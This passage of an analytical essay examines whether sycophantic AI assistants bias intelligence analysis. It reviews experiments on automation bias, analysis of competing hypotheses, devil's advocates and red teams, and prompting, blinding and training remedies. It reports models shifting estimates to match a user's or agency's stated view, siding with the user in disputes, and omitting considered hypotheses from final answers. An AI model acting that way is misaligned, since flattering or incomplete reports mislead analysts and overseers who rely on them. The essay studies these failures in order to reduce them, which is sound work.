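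Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* told military readers that the Wharton researchers had found that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. This changes the meaning of cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave use to describe people who scrutinise an answer too little and so may not notice that it is wrong. The distinction matters because an analyst who knew that a draft was wrong could at least tell a colleague.

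In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave added time pressure. Accurate AI answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This is a concern for work like the agencies' 2002 estimate on Iraq, whose drafters had less than two weeks to produce the first draft. They had good reason to welcome a quick answer and little time to test it.

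### Cadets and aircraft

Experiments on automation bias come closer to security work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

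People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after its advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it before they have learned its limits. But these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Changing an answer was right whenever the advice was correct and the first answer was not.

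In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right, which were about half of the total, so they understate the risk from wrong advice. For only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

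The cadets also followed advice nearly twice as often when they were told its source had been thoroughly tested as when they were told it was still in training. It made little difference whether the source was a human or an AI. A careful user should rely more on a well-tested source, but this works only if the description is accurate. An agency would presumably describe its assistant as well tested, and those tests might not have covered sycophancy.

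Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because people's background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice, while the public identified 52 per cent, little better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. But the gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not fully explain it either. Another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

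The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably includes cadets who agreed with the advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The study analysed 516, so it seems to have counted nearly all of them, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would apparently count as having rejected the advice. The figure therefore probably does not show that analysts ignore good warnings often enough to make an honest assistant of little use.

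The aircraft test also can't measure the harm done by agreement. When advice confirms a wrong first answer, the participant has no reason to change it, and the test records no new mistake. The cadets' result is encouraging for cases where an assistant contradicts an analyst to follow the agency's view, but it is much less informative about cases where the assistant confirms what the analyst already thought.

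### What practitioners expect

There seems to be no public trial in which working intelligence analysts used an agreeable assistant, so the best evidence about experienced staff is about their opinions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and AI experts between late April and mid-July. Among the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, and the median length of service was ten years.

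When asked where AI offered the military the greatest opportunities, 61 per cent of respondents chose intelligence analysis and threat prediction, more than chose any other area except cyber defence. In written answers, respondents expected AI to get through volumes of material in which analysts now "drown". Almost as often, they said that someone must verify its output, and named "overreliance and automation bias" as a challenge. One worried about people not understanding what they had handed over to AI and which of their own skills had faded.

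Experienced people are evidently aware of the danger. But the respondents were not a random sample, and more than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so ordinary analysts may think about it less. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Even a representative survey would show only what people believe about overreliance, and they may behave differently, as the participants who distrusted AI did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

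People have claimed, without documentation, that sycophantic AI shaped US decisions in the 2026 Iran war. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes. This does not show that Claude's answers were sycophantic or changed any decision.

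### Expertise, colleagues and accountability

Analysts have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Shaw and Nave found that participants who scored higher on reasoning tests and enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to surrender to the chatbot, and agencies presumably hire many such people. A naval specialist would also see why the broken winch mattered without help. Subject knowledge gives an analyst something to check an answer against, which participants in the number experiment lacked.

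But expertise can fade if people stop using it. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who may have become worse at diagnosing patients unaided as they repeatedly deferred to AI. An expert on a country is best placed to question an answer about it, but may also have learned the subject from the agency's own papers. An answer that repeats those papers will then look correct to the expert.

Review by colleagues could help, although none of these experiments tested this. Suppose one participant in the number task guesses "numbers that go up by two" and receives 8-10-12 from a sycophantic chatbot. Another guesses "a number, its double and its triple" and receives 4-8-12. Each sequence supports the guess of the person who received it. If the two compare notes, they will find that each sequence rules out the other person's guess. Both would then have to reconsider, which is what coordination between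 agencies should achieve.

Comparing notes would help participants little if the chatbot had steered them both toward the same wrong rule. Analysts would face the same problem with an assistant that always selected evidence pointing to an attack. So review should work better against an assistant that flatters individual analysts than against one that favours the agency's assumption, unless reviewers see evidence the assistant did not select. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams as a next step. In Miao and colleagues' study, expert reviewers passed most of the slanted statistical reports, so reviewers may also miss slanted intelligence analysis.

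Shaw and Nave tested accountability more directly in their third experiment, where they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This improved participants' performance and may have made them somewhat less inclined to surrender to the AI, but wrong AI answers still reduced their accuracy.

An intelligence analyst would seldom receive such clear feedback. Months may pass before anyone learns what the survey ships were doing, and if patrol boats scare the ships off, no one may ever find out. US rules hold staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI, which may give analysts a reason to check the assistant's work if they expect their managers to blame them for wrong conclusions. If they expect blame mainly for departing from the agency's line, they have a reason to accept an answer that repeats it.

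Agencies could learn more by watching how their own staff use these tools. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was doing so, or that it was taking steps to keep users' judgement from weakening. A former senior military official who had helped introduce AI in combat settings thought the rush to deploy the models might explain this.

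## Whether structured techniques and red teams reduce the bias

Intelligence agencies already have set procedures, called structured analytic techniques, that are meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and its assumptions open to challenge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, a 2004 law required US agencies to use such techniques, and Britain and other countries made similar reforms. An agency could use them to catch an AI assistant's bias, or have the assistant run them, as in the "Chief Skeptic" proposal, but either plan depends on whether the techniques work.

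*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes the main structured techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what their argument takes for granted and question it. They can also list the events they would expect to see if a threat were growing, known as indicators, and review the list regularly. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement, whatever he or she believes, and a red team challenges a judgement or plan, often by reasoning as the adversary would.

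Official confidence in structured techniques and red teams is high. The introduction to *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, a CIA essay by the tradecraft expert Jack Davis, says his remedies for analysts' psychological traps lie chiefly in such challenges. Heuer's own guide, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

### How ACH works

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence that supports what they already believe. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses, then the relevant evidence, and puts both into a grid. Each cell gets a score from −2 (the report is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst works across the rows, scoring each report against every hypothesis before moving on to the next report.

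Suppose that the analyst in the cable case has three hypotheses and five reports, two of them new. The scores are invented.

| Report | Preparing sabotage | Seabed science | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellites photograph the ships loitering over the cables | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. A crew radios about a broken winch | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3. A source passes on a rumour that the navy has plans for the cables | +2 | −1 | 0 |
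| 4. The ships broadcast their positions throughout | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| 5. Months earlier, a university announced a seabed survey on this route | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−3** | **−1** | **−2** |

Next, the analyst removes reports that do not help separate the hypotheses and adds up only the negative scores. Seabed science has the least evidence against it, so ACH ranks it as most likely. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few reports. Here it depends heavily on report 4. If the broadcast positions proved false and the analyst dropped that report, sabotage and science would tie at −1. Finally, the analyst writes up the likelihood of all the hypotheses, not just the favourite, and lists future observations that would change the ranking.

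If the ships would loiter like this equally often under every hypothesis, report 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the analyst can drop it without loss. Twenty such photographs would not change the assessment either, though a draft that cited all twenty would look well supported. The radio call does not help distinguish sabotage from scientific work, because saboteurs and scientists both need winches.

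But evidence can be consistent with every hypothesis and still be more probable under one than another. If saboteurs would loiter over the cables 90 per cent of the time and scientists only 30 per cent, the photographs fit both hypotheses but favour sabotage by three to one. An analyst using ACH might enter +1 in both cells and discard useful evidence.

Ignoring the positive scores can also give odd results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe a hypothesis that scores +2 on four reports and −2 on a fifth. ACH ranks it below a rival that scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1, although almost nothing supports the rival. Mandel and his colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single report can rarely refute a claim that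 a particular country is building a weapon.

ACH also has no step for estimating how likely each hypothesis is before weighing the evidence, so it gives no weight to a prior estimate, even one based on a good forecasting record. Leaving out this step also doesn't reliably protect the analyst from an agency's assumptions, which can easily shape the hypotheses, evidence and ratings in the grid.

### How an assistant could tilt the grid

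An assistant that leans toward the agency's view could distort the result when it lists the hypotheses, before it scores anything. If it listed only three kinds of hostile plan, ACH could not favour seabed science as the explanation, because the matrix would have no column for it.

The choice of evidence matters just as much. If the assistant's search missed reports 4 and 5, sabotage would have no negative scores and would come first. Repetition has a similar effect. If three documents retold the same rumour and the assistant entered each as a separate report, science would fall from −1 to −3, level with sabotage. Repeated articles once made one source on Iraq look like several in the same way.

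Bias is probably hardest to catch in the scoring. An assistant could reason that saboteurs would broadcast their positions to look innocent, and that the university's announcement might be a cover. Both of those scores for sabotage would then become 0. Changing just these two of the fifteen cells would move sabotage from last place to first, and each change would have a plausible explanation. CIA analysts treated the rocket explanation for Iraq's tubes in the same way. Since *Intelligence Without Integrity* found that models changed their estimates to suit a user's stated goal, there is little reason to assume they would fill in these cells neutrally.

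### Trials of ACH on people

One early trial suggested that ACH helps beginners more than analysts. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants compared three explanations for the explosion, whose cause remains unknown: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a gun captain had planted a device. Lehner and colleagues republished the experiment in 2008.

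The evidence arrived in four rounds, and after each round participants divided 100 points among the explanations. Half of them filled in an ACH grid as they read. If people's beliefs affected how they read new evidence, their confidence in an explanation would correlate with how strongly they thought the next round supported it. The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants mostly gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred, and seldom misread whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted an explanation.

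Among participants with no analysis experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the 12 who had worked in intelligence, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, again within the range of chance. Each subgroup had only five or seven members. The group without ACH also scored its evidence at the end rather than while reading, which makes the two groups less comparable.

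Mandel and colleagues ran a stronger test on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just received a half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the other half used any method they liked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work, so the two papers describe one experiment.

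The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The correct answer, assuming the traits were independent, was a 46 per cent chance that he was from the Conda tribe and lower chances for the other three.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
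|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Final conclusion matched their own earlier working, where this could be checked | 64% | 100% |

The first three differences could be due to chance, but none of them suggests that ACH made judgements much better. ACH did help analysts recognise which traits were informative, but their conclusions were not more accurate as a result. Their ratings of the traits' usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

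The task put ACH at some disadvantage. On the 12 traits alone, the man fits the small Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda. Conda is still the better answer because that tribe has six times as many people, but ACH does not account for tribe size. Intelligence analysts often face the same problem, though. Cable sabotage is rare and ordinary surveys are common, so an analyst who ignores those frequencies may overestimate the chance of sabotage.

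All 25 ACH analysts drew a grid, but only five followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and only one scored the evidence consistently. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training people in ACH than about ACH followed exactly. Dhami and colleagues note that a UK Defence Intelligence manual also departs from the method by telling analysts to add up scores for how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. The analysts were also fairly new, averaging 14 months' experience. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on messier real problems. They may be right, but ACH's supporters recommend it especially for large amounts of material, and the experiment used only 12 traits on a sheet of paper.

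Martha Whitesmith, then a doctoral student at King's College London, used a scenario closer to real work, adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Participants judged two hypotheses, and some used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to Britain's intelligence agencies. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the undue influence of information that came early or late. The study had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it can't rule one out. The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on whether participants judged a report credible.

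The experiment in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no confirmation bias for ACH to correct. Participants preferred questions about evidence that might clear the suspect whether or not they were given ACH, and those given it mostly failed to apply it properly.

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' accuracy more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error by 35 per cent. They then averaged all 50 analysts' adjusted answers, which brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging. But averaging would not remove a mistake that all 50 had learned from the same earlier agency papers.

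### The critique and the defence

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang and colleagues offer a general explanation for these disappointing results. They argue that the techniques treat each bias as running in only one direction, so a method that corrects overconfidence may leave analysts underconfident. This worry is realistic because Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already too cautious. Chang and colleagues also argue that breaking a judgement into many small, vaguely defined steps adds random variation, which fits well with the ACH group's inconsistent scoring.

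Defenders reply that structured techniques have aims besides accuracy. A grid leaves what Heuer's guide calls an "audit trail", so a reviewer can see which hypotheses the analyst considered and dispute a single score. According to Artner and colleagues, structured techniques also help groups find exactly where they disagree. In their small pilot review of papers from three US intelligence organisations, the minority that used such techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. But the logic was not always clear even in those papers, and analysts who chose a structured technique may have been more careful to begin with.

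The defence is reasonable, and the British experiment partly supports it. Nine of the 25 analysts with a grid reached a conclusion that did not match it. The researchers could discover this because the analysts had written down their scores, and a manager could do the same. But a record helps only if it shows how the analyst reached the judgement, and a grid filled in afterwards to justify a conclusion would look just as orderly. When Artner and colleagues interviewed staff in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work.

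### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, tested whether a willingness to argue is enough to make a devil's advocate effective. Some discussion groups had a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority. In others, a member argued the same position because the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissent led the rest of the group to think of more and better solutions than the assigned role did, even when the person playing the role was known to agree with the position.

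In related research, people who heard a devil's advocate sometimes produced new arguments for the view they already held, and Artner and colleagues cite studies in which people's confidence in that view rose. One likely reason is that people feel they have considered the other side. They may also assume that an advocate who has finished the assignment will not mind losing the argument.

Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing an unchallenged expert recommendation. An agency cannot order its analysts to disagree sincerely, so if none do, an assigned critic may be the best it can get at short notice.

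### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, who became known as Team B, write their own assessments of Soviet forces from the same secret material that agency analysts used. A board of presidential advisers had pressed for the exercise because it suspected the agency of underrating the Soviet Union. Team B's best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a gloomier view of the threat than the official one.

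The panel concluded that Soviet leaders sought military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Several of its claims later looked badly exaggerated. In *Killing Detente* (1998), the historian Anne Hessing Cahn notes that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the navy might therefore have already deployed one unseen. Analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's missing weapons 26 years later.

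Pipes defended Team B's work in a 1986 article, arguing that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. That was a fair criticism of the agency's method, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight such a war, but it doesn't justify Team B's numbers. Team B seems to have been right to challenge the CIA's assumption, but it then substituted a more alarming assumption of its own.

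The critics in the exercise all thought the agency was not worried enough, and nobody appointed a third panel of people who thought it was too worried. The exercise was therefore very unlikely to produce a calmer estimate. An agency could repeat this mistake today with a one-line prompt asking its AI assistant to find signs of sabotage that its analysts have missed. A fairer exercise would put the same effort into finding signs of research.

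### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the surprise of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent unit whose job was to dissent. It is often called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the intelligence research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced and respected officers staffed it. Their papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers, so a superior could not suppress them as one had suppressed Lieutenant Siman-Tov's.

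Little is publicly known about the unit's work before October 2023 because its papers are secret. The Israeli press reported after the attack that the unit's head had issued warnings in the preceding weeks questioning whether Hamas was still deterred. The unit dissented without persuading its readers if those reports are accurate, but it may have shared the assumption it existed to question if they overstate what it wrote. These two failures would need different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell which one occurred.

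If a unit objects to nearly every assessment, right or wrong, the bare fact that it objects should not change anybody's mind, so even open-minded readers can easily discount it. Such a unit is the reverse of Goldman's follower, who agrees whatever the truth is. A busy general who has seen many of its papers might reasonably stop reading them, and would then miss the one with a good argument.

### When models run the techniques

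An AI model can fill in a grid covering hundreds of reports in minutes, and ordinary software can add up the scores without errors. This would help with the inconsistency that Dhami and colleagues found, but not with bias in the scores themselves. A neat grid with the same bias in every row might be more persuasive than an analyst's untidy one.

There seems to be no public trial in which models applied analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to intelligence reports while the experimenters varied the agency's view. Existing tools have had less demanding tests. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgements and compares how well a collection of documents supports each. Its designers assessed it through worked scenarios and experts' comments, which can show whether analysts might want such a tool but not whether it makes them more accurate.

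In the largest relevant test, *Before the Action*, published in July 2026, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. They removed the experts' conclusions from each case and asked the models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once after choosing from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, adapted from an intelligence textbook. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts on 1,500 comparisons.

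The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5, a weak performer, gained 88 rating points and won 21 per cent of its comparisons, up from 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60 points and won 57 per cent, down from 72 per cent. A model's performance without the techniques did not predict whether it would benefit from them.

The detailed scores are more encouraging for intelligence analysis. In the three scientific fields, where models gave a single hypothesis, the techniques raised the average rating of only three of the 15 models. In finance, computer failures and accident investigations, where models could offer several hypotheses, the techniques raised the average rating of 11. These three fields are more like the cable case, in which an analyst has scattered reports and needs a good list of explanations. The fields differ in other ways too,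 so the number of hypotheses may not explain the difference in results.

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and noticed a fault they call "candidate compression", in which a model identifies several plausible explanations but leaves most of them out of its final answer. In the cable case, the assistant could mention seabed science in its notes but leave it out of the draft, and a reviewer who had only the draft would not know that the assistant had considered it.

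The benchmark can't show whether structured techniques reduce sycophancy, because none of the prompts included an agency's opinion for the models to agree with. The ratings measured how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they were true.

### Whether an AI devil's advocate really dissents

An AI devil's advocate is a clear case of assigned dissent, because it argues on instruction and its readers know this. If Nemeth's result applies to AI, they may treat the objections as a formality and become more confident in what they already thought. That is uncertain, because her experiments used human advocates, and people seem to be influenced by AI systems even when they distrust them.

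In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues had small groups make decisions with advice from a predictive AI system while a language model played devil's advocate. They found some evidence that a model arguing against the system's advice helped groups judge when to rely on that advice. However, the participants were not analysts and had no agency doctrine to defend.

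Another difficulty is that a model told to object will nearly always find something to object to. The relentlessly critical model in Balani and Panda's experiment rejected a real effect almost as often as a spurious one. Its instruction was extreme, but an analyst would have learned almost nothing from the model's rejections. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, too, contradicting people's guesses helped less than ignoring those guesses.

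So what an objection says matters much more than whether one is raised. If a draft calls sabotage likely, an assistant might reply that the evidence is limited, that intentions are hard to read and that the analyst should consider lowering the stated confidence. These points apply to almost any intelligence paper, and the analyst can deal with them by adding a cautious sentence. A more useful assistant would point out that these ships had left their position signals on, although saboteurs would have a strong reason to switch them off, and that the only report on intentions is a rumour. The analyst would then have to answer those specific points or change the judgement.

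An agency can check which kind of critic it has by giving the assistant two versions of a draft, one that deals properly with the broadcast positions and one that leaves them out. If the assistant raises similar doubts about both, it is probably objecting as a formality. The assistant also needs to see the raw reports during this check, because it cannot tell what a draft omits from the draft alone.

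## Whether prompting, training and testing reduce the bias

An agency can also try to change how the assistant responds by rewording requests, hiding the agency's opinion or choosing a model trained to resist pressure. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on trivia, personal advice and everyday disputes. There seem to be no public tests on intelligence reports, so the effects there may be larger or smaller.

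### Turning assertions into questions

The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions for *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The questions were on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, half of which denied the claim. Some assertions were plain statements, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or "the user believes". The resulting 440 prompts covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine.

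GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. The more certain the user sounded in an assertion, the higher the answer scored.

Dubois and colleagues then tested ways to make answers to assertions less sycophantic. The table shows their estimates, which come from a statistical model and have no natural unit. Lower values mean less sycophancy.

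| What happened to the assertion | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as usual | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrote it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

Rewriting within one model takes a few lines in the system prompt, while rewriting with a separate model adds a second request and some delay. The separate model probably works better because the answering model never receives the user's opinion.

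*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) supports this explanation. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as a cat's name. On average, models agreed 24 points more often when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than when the user asked only the question. Ending a prompt with a question therefore doesn't help much if the prompt still includes the user's opinion.

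In the cable case, software could turn "I am convinced the ships are preparing sabotage" into "Are the ships preparing sabotage?" But it would leave "What do the reports show about the ships' preparations for sabotage?" unchanged, because that is already a question, even though it assumes sabotage. Rewriting the analyst's words also doesn't change the system prompt or the archive, so it would probably reduce agreement with the analyst more than agreement with the agency. The agency could also reword its mission statement from "track preparations for sabotage" to "find out what the ships are doing", though nobody seems to have tested this.

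The study has other limits. Its questions had no correct answers, so it can't show that rewording makes answers more accurate. Two of the three models it tested were also the graders. It covered only single questions, whereas an analyst may argue with an assistant for hours.

Telling a model to resist the user can also make it ignore good information. When Shapira and colleagues gave models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. Across the four leading models in the study, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in deference to these other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

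### Hiding the agency's view

A stronger measure is to withhold the agency's view until the model has assessed the evidence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared withholding information with telling a model to disregard it. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about dishes, and gave two older models both sides' accounts in full, changing only the label that showed which side was the user's.

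Switching the label moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of siding with a party by more than 10,000. Telling the model to ignore the label, or to answer as if it didn't know which side was the user's, reduced the bias but left much of it. Telling it not to be sycophantic overcorrected, producing a bias of 5.9 against the user.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen the parties only under names such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias more than any instruction did. But GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A more cautious reading is that knowing which party was the user still had some influence.

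To avoid this leftover bias, an agency could have its software send the raw reports to one copy of the model, without the mission statement, old assessments or analyst's opinion, and store the probability it returns. A second copy would then read the agency's view and explain any change it makes to that probability. The analyst would see both figures and the explanation, so the second copy's figure would not be final.

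The agency has to withhold its view from the model completely, because asking the model to ignore it may backfire. In a related test on race and gender, Christian and Mazor left the full case in the conversation and asked GPT-4.1 to judge only a version that omitted race and gender. Its answers then differed from those of a copy that never saw those details by nearly twice as much as when it received no special instruction.

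Blinding at least doubles the computing, and it can remove information the model needs. A copy that isn't told a source may be under enemy control will accept the source's denial of an attack as true. The agency could share its notes about sources and withhold only its estimate of the threat. Even then, the reports may reveal the estimate, for example if someone has filed a photograph of the ships under "sabotage preparations". Models don't reliably remove such clues. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write its own blinded requests in the race and gender test, it often left in pronouns that revealed a person's gender.

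Using several models is a weaker substitute, since models share many mistakes and may all lean toward the same mission statement. If three models move toward the agency's view by 30, 10 and 2 points, their average moves by 14 points, which is worse than using the third model alone. Comparing models may be more useful for detecting the bias. If they agree before seeing the agency's view but disagree after reading it, a reviewer should ask what in that view changed their answers.

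### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can train a model to correct mistaken users by giving it pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the user is wrong in every example, the model may learn to disagree even when the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a way to prevent this, using 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions. In half of them the user suggests a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it, and in the other half the user is right and the preferred reply agrees.

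Suppressing sycophancy can have side effects besides needless disagreement. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models gave up a correct answer under pressure, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing real evidence. They then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure.

On a fact-checking task, this training made Llama 3.1 give way 33 percentage points less often, but also correct its mistakes 54 points less often when it received a reference note. On questions about obscure people and works, the training improved both behaviours. Three of the four models became worse at using evidence on three of the four tasks. The fourth, Qwen3, gave way least often before the training, which made it give way more often on every task.

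After training on both behaviours together, Llama 3.1 gave way 26 points less often on the fact-checking task and used evidence about as well as before. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two behaviours still did not improve together.

These models are far smaller than the ones agencies are likely to buy, but there are signs that the problem is general. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in open-source models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The two behaviours seem to share some internal mechanisms. An assistant that resisted correction would also be dangerous, because it might keep its first interpretation of the survey ships as new reports arrived, much as Israeli analysts held on to the Conception in 1973.

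An agency that tunes its own model also needs to know which stage of training causes sycophancy. Most researchers blame the stage in which models are trained on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced three families of open models through every stage and found that sycophancy arose mainly in earlier stages, when the models learned to continue text and then to imitate example answers. Parikh's results don't fully agree. In one of the same families, a user's stated choice raised agreement by 19 points before the preference stage and 42 points after it. The studies used different tests, so both results may hold for what each measured.

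*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up sycophancy from training examples written by another model, even when the examples seem neutral. An agency that trained its model on practice assessments written by a commercial chatbot could therefore pass on the chatbot's sycophancy. Measuring sycophancy after each stage of tuning is safer than relying on an inspection of the data.

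### Training staff and keeping records

Kwik argues that design can never fully remove sycophancy, so militaries should also train the people who use these systems. Officers would learn about the risk and avoid wording known to make a model conform. This is sensible but untested, and it may be hard to say which wording to avoid. In Parikh's experiment, models agreed less with a user who ended with "right?" than with one who ended with "maybe?", by 27 points on average in one version of the test. But Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users sounded more certain, so a list of forbidden phrases would be unreliable. Teaching analysts to leave their opinion out of the request is simpler and fits both sets of results.

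The aircraft experiment with the cadets did not test a training course, although the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) suggests that such training works.

Some people in the US intelligence profession want analysts to disclose which parts of an assessment came from AI and which prompts they used. They also want agencies to keep audit logs and to review cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. If an assessment of the survey ships proved wrong, a reviewer could use the logs to rerun the analyst's request without the mission statement and see whether the conclusion changed.

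For this to work, the log must include the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the exact model version, because the analyst's prompt may be a single neutral question. Such logs would be expensive to protect because they would gather secret material in one place. An agency should also review some assessments that proved right. If it studied only missed attacks, it would probably keep adjusting its assistant to warn of threats more readily.

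### What US procurement rules require

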